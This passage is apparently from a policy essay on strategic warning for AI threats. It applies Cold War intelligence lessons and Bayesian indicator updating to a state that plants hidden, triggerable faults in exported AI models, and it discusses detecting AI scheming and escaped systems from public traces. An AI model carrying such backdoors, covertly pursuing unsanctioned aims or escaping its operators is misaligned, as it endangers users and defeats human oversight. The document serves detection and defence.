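Stigler's best-known examples are nuclear sites that the United States did not attack. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson of the US Air Force said that, if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". President Kennedy later considered striking China's nuclear programme, perhaps with unmarked planes. Stigler writes that, in hindsight, those who resisted these attacks were clearly right.

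The peace that followed is only weak evidence that leaving the sites alone was safe. An analyst might have thought it equally likely that doing so carried a 2 per cent or a 40 per cent risk of nuclear war. Peace was likely in both cases, with chances of 98 and 60 per cent. Seeing it hold therefore raises the probability that the risk was 2 per cent from 50 per cent to just 62 per cent.

Stigler himself doesn't treat the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis as proof that it was safe. He suggests that Kennedy may have taken the greatest unnecessary risk in American history, because Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even". Waiting should be judged by its risk too. The crisis could happen only because the Soviet Union had been left to build its arsenal, so if Kennedy's estimate was right, part of that risk should be counted against the decision to wait.

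However, waiting can be dangerous and still be the better choice. An attack in 1950 might have missed bombs that nobody knew about, and would probably have delayed the Soviet programme without ending it. The Soviet army could also have marched into Western Europe in response. If attacking carried a 50 per cent risk of a major war and waiting carried 20 per cent, the people who opposed an attack were right. Stigler's case is strongest when it rests on comparing these two risks.

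How well the Cold War comparison applies to AI depends on whether a government that waits could still protect itself. When the Soviet Union and China got the bomb, the United States kept its own, so it could still deter them. If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, as Fearon expects, a government that waits too long to act against a rival's AI can still protect itself. If deterrence doesn't survive, the Cold War offers very little guidance, because the states that waited then never risked losing the power to retaliate.

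## Choosing warning signs and revising the assessment

A government that decides to wait should know what would change its mind. An *indicator* is an observable event, named in advance, that would make a threat more or less likely. Agreeing on indicators is hard, so it is better to work through disagreements before a crisis. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define an unmistakable sign of a coming war. The officers disputed each other's definitions, and after more than 90 minutes the argument was still growing more bitter.

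### Grabo's method

Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, spent most of her career trying to foresee surprise attacks. She wrote a classified textbook on the subject in the early 1970s, and a shorter public version appeared as *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002).

In about 1948, American agencies began compiling indicator lists of steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war, such as calling up reservists. Grabo draws the entries from logic (what any country must do before it attacks), from the particular country's doctrine, and from what that country did in its last real crisis. An AI threat with no record has no last crisis, so the list has to rely on logic and doctrine.

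Grabo did not expect too much of these lists. A country preparing for war takes only a fraction of the listed steps, and outsiders see only a fraction of those. She wrote that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". Someone still has to judge what the items mean together.

An indicator is useful if someone can observe it, it is more or less likely when the threat is real than when it is not, and it appears early enough to act on.

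The absence of a warning sign is evidence only if somebody could have observed the sign. Grabo distinguishes a true negative, where somebody has looked for a sign and not found it, from a lack of information. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops to Cuba, and no rumour of their departure reached the West. An analyst who reported "no unusual movements in the Soviet Union" that summer would have presented a lack of information as a true negative.

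Grabo judges a warning sign by how rare it is in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. Countries almost never take some steps, such as full national mobilisation, except to fight, so she rejects the common claim that all indicators are ambiguous. Few signs of an AI threat are that clear, because most of the relevant activity is dual use.

A warning sign is early enough if it leaves time to respond. If a power company needs 18 months to replace a foreign AI model, a sign that appears in the last week of peace comes too late. But analysts can rarely tell how much time a sign leaves. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, while preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. Most agencies therefore stopped sorting their indicators into early and late.

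### Eight indicators for one threat

For example, an analyst might start with a 5 per cent probability that a particular state has a programme to hide faults in the AI models it exports, so that it can trigger them in a war. The ratios in the table, which are illustrative, show how many times as likely each sign is with such a programme as without one.

| Kind | Indicator | Who could see it | Ratio | 5% becomes |
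|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | State institutes publish ways to hide faults that survive safety training | Anyone | 1.2 | 6% |
| Intent | Military doctrine calls for disabling an enemy through software it has bought | Specialists | 1.5 | 7% |
| Preparation | The state bans the export version from its own ministries and power grid | Diplomats, journalists | 3 | 14% |
| Preparation | Security officers gain the right to alter models before export | Defectors, spies | 4 | 17% |
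| Preparation | A model writes exploitable code only for foreign defence contractors | Testers | 20 | 51% |
| Intent | The developer lets foreign inspectors examine its models and training data | Inspectors | 0.25 | 1% |
| Preparation | The state's own army and grid run the export version unchanged | Inspectors | 0.4 | 2% |
| Preparation | A search that would find 40% of such faults finds none | Testers | 0.6 | 3% |

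The capability sign hardly matters, because researchers who want to defend against hidden faults publish the same work. The ban on the export version looks more suspicious, but a state might also impose it because that version lacks the censorship required at home. Writing down the best harmless explanation for each sign helps the analyst avoid overstating the ratio. The last three rows give specific things to look for that would lower the estimate.

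Colleagues will disagree about the ratios, and it helps to find out where. Grabo recalls that one analyst might put the probability at 60 to 80 per cent and another at 10 to 20 on the same warning question. Sometimes they disagreed because one of them had not seen a vital piece of evidence.

### Working one update

Suppose security officers would gain the right to alter models in 40 per cent of states with a sabotage programme and 10 per cent of states without one. Of 1,000 states like this one, 50 would have a programme, and 20 of those would show the sign. Of the other 950, 95 would show it. Of the 115 states showing the sign, 20 would therefore have a programme, so the sign raises the estimate from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent.

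Using odds is quicker. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by the ratio of 4 gives 4 to 19, which is again about 17 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the sign occurred. If the analyst has only a defector's word for it, the ratio is smaller. Suppose the defector would report the change in 80 per cent of cases where it had happened and in 10 per cent of cases where it had not. The report is then only 2.2 times as likely with a programme as without one, and the estimate rises to 10.5 per cent.

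Suppose that two newspapers report the change, and that each report alone would justify the full ratio of 4. If the analyst treats them as independent, the odds become 16 to 19 and the estimate rises to 46 per cent. But if both reporters spoke to the same official, the second story adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 17 per cent. An analyst who also counted a third story from that official as independent would reach 77 per cent.

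Many reports are only partly independent, as when the second reporter also rang somebody else. The analyst should then estimate how likely the second story was, given the first, both with a programme and without one. If the chances were 60 per cent with a programme and 50 per cent without, the second story multiplies the odds of a programme by only 1.2, raising the estimate from 17 to 20 per cent. Grabo warns that press coverage of foreign threats largely reflects what governments already know, because officials brief the reporters. A ministry can therefore mistake a newspaper report of its own suspicions for independent confirmation.

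She also recommends a chronology that lists each event by the date it happened, not the date somebody reported it. For AI threats, the chronology should also record each report's original source, so that repeated stories are easy to spot.

### RYAN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a programme to detect preparations for a surprise Western nuclear attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the programme using the files of the Stasi, the East German security service, which helped to run it. By 1986 the programme's catalogue contained 292 indicators of such preparations. Soviet intelligence wanted information about stocks in blood banks, the heads of churches and banks, and activity around the White House car park.

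According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, officers had to report alarming signs even if they doubted them. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Reports collected this way are almost worthless as evidence of an attack because they mainly show that officers followed orders. If officers would send something alarming in 95 of 100 months when an attack was coming and in 90 of 100 when it wasn't, an alarming report would be less than 1.1 times as likely before an attack as at other times.

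The length of the list made the problem worse, because if each of the 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about 15 would appear every month. Neither service seems to have ranked the signs, and the files do not show how many had to appear to indicate an attack. Some signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet side would have prepared for war, while others, such as large military exercises, were a normal part of NATO's year.

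Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) publishes documents that support Gordievsky's account of RYAN and show that worries about war reached the Politburo, though it notes that few Soviet sources are available. Fischer had concluded in *A Cold War Conundrum* that the scare was real, but after reading the East German files he wrote that he and others had been too impressed by Gordievsky's account and the stark tone of the KGB cables. In 1981, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov had privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

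RYAN plausibly increased Soviet anxiety, as Schaefer suggests, but nobody can measure by how much. The programme's momentum is easier to document. Its monthly reports continued until April 1989, and one from September 1987, with a title about signs of a sudden nuclear attack, covered NATO's elimination of nuclear missiles.

A ministry that told its embassies to look for AI sabotage could easily receive many warning signs even if there were no sabotage, since every large model has faults and any fault could look like a sign. It should also ask the embassies to report reassuring signs and to say whether they believe what they are sending, and it should estimate how many warning signs to expect in a month without sabotage.

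The National Intelligence University's review of research on warning (2024) concludes that warning requires focusing on possibilities over probabilities. This is good advice for listing warning signs, because an analyst who includes only likely steps will miss the unusual ones. The Soviet RYAN program is a reason not to follow it when weighing the reports that come back.

### Signs that opponents avoid

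An opponent who learns which signs analysts watch can avoid them or fake them. In the example, 60 per cent of states with a sabotage programme might ban the export version at home, compared with 20 per cent of other states. If the guilty states discover that foreigners are watching for a ban, fewer of them will impose one. Once only 20 per cent of them do, a ban no longer helps to distinguish them from other states. An analyst who still used the old figures would find the absence of a ban reassuring and wrongly cut the estimate from 5 to 2.6 per cent.

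Warning signs can also be easy to fake. Bollinger and colleagues give a low value to one sign of an AI agent, activity at a pace no human could sustain, because others can mimic it.

The best indicators are steps a programme can hardly do without. For example, a saboteur has to test a hidden fault even when others are watching closely. Keeping part of the list secret also helps, as long as nobody becomes too confident in it. Western agencies considered their sources in East Berlin better than those anywhere else in the communist world, but East Germany still surprised them in August 1961 by closing the border through the city almost in front of Western patrols.

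### Small signs that nobody adds up

Analysts can also leave an estimate unchanged because no single report seems significant enough to move it. Suppose there are six independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely with a programme as without one. Any one of them would raise a 5 per cent estimate to only 7 per cent, so a busy analyst might reasonably leave the figure alone. But an analyst who dismisses each sign in turn will still be at 5 per cent after all six, when together they multiply the odds by 11 and should raise the estimate to 37 per cent.

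Grabo saw colleagues find a separate innocent explanation for every report, until they had destroyed the warning "thread by thread". After Czechoslovakia was invaded, she asked a senior intelligence officer why the agencies had never judged the invasion probable. He blamed the fear of being wrong. Analysts knew that a false alarm would hurt them more than a missed attack, because they could always say afterward that the evidence had been insufficient.

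The agencies then overcorrected. Officials who had been slowest to expect the invasion began to worry that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on its border. A recent failure can distort the next estimate as badly as complacency distorted the last one, so analysts should keep the ratios they wrote down beforehand unless they have a reason to change them besides embarrassment about the failure.

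A later study applied the odds calculation to the evidence on Cuba in 1962. It put the odds at more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September and at 1 to 1 by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the photographs. This shift is much larger than Kent thought the evidence could justify. The study is suggestive, but Grabo cautions that such exercises tend to leave out the false and irrelevant reports that analysts had to read at the time.

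Software can help keep the running total. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) rated tracking indicators of conflict as one of AI's two most promising uses in this field. They found that no AI system could reliably predict conflicts, partly because conflicts are rare and depend on leaders' sometimes impulsive decisions. Models have improved greatly since April 2025, but a threat with no record still gives them no past cases to learn from.

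Even a correct estimate can fail to produce a response. Grabo recalls that analysts using indicators foresaw the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's entry into the war. A newcomer remarked that the analysts couldn't have done a very good job, because nobody believed them. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum between complete success and complete failure. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the analysts saw the danger, whether they told the minister plainly, and whether the minister had time to act.

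### Reporting duties and company thresholds

Some warnings about AI now come from incident reports required by law. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists three laws that require such reports. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act since 2 August 2026, while New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027.

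These reporting duties should reveal serious incidents that a company notices in its own systems. They are much less likely to expose a state that runs its own model, or a fault that nobody has triggered yet. A developer that had hidden a fault on its government's orders would be very unlikely to report it. The reports also come after something has gone wrong, and they help only if the office that receives them can work out who was responsible and stop the harm.

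Companies have also made *if-then commitments*, promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Anthropic's ASL-3 policy is an example. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that level, which is an advantage because AI forecasts differ so widely. The tests behind these commitments can detect a dangerous rise in the capability of the company's own models, but not another developer's progress or any government's intentions.

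Mengesha and colleagues note that the thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They also report that Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. News that an American model has crossed a threshold is a capability sign with a ratio close to 1 for the sabotage question.

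### Looking for traces in public

Bollinger and colleagues identify 12 traces that an AI system acting outside human control might leave in open or partly open sources. Chatbot conversations that users post online are among the most practical. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 such transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its users did not give it. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. Some of that rise could reflect more people using AI agents and posting what the agents did, so the rate per conversation would be a better indicator than the count.

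An AI system that has escaped its operators may also be detectable through network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, since it may still need their computers to run its own model. But much of the most revealing data is private, and outsiders can see little of a system that runs entirely on its owner's machines.

The study leaves out deliberate misuse by people, so its methods would not be aimed at a hostile state, though some of the traces, such as procurement records, could still help an analyst watching a government. Nobody has tested the methods on a confirmed loss of control, because there hasn't been one.

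### Planning without a likelihood

Mengesha and colleagues start from what a government would have to do if a threat arrived, whereas the other sources are meant to help somebody notice one. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 years. A threat with no record may therefore be missing only because nobody can defend a numerical estimate for it. Ranking a risk highly doesn't guarantee good plans for it. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

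In their pilot, researchers from Arcadia Impact and the University of Oxford chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. The scenarios covered biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. The biological scenarios, for example, differ in whether anybody intends the harm, whether the actor has authority to use the AI, and how many people have access to it. For each scenario, the team asked whether a given government capability would help, whether officials could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated the capability's effectiveness and side effects.

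Capabilities for coordination, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most of the decision rules tested. When only measures that could stop a crisis by themselves were counted, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios, while the figure for containing a deployed AI system rose to 32 per cent. All but one of the rated capabilities generally needed advance preparation.

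The results are very provisional. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each once or twice, and assumed a generally competent government. The method can expose a gap, such as the lack of any office with the power to shut down a data centre. It would not detect an attack, and the team deliberately set no triggers for action.

A government can use indicators to decide when to take each step. It could decide now which institution would lead the response to AI sabotage, since that costs little and doesn't depend on the estimate. Replacing a foreign model is expensive, so it could wait to do that until the estimate passes an agreed level, provided that level is low enough to leave time for the replacement.
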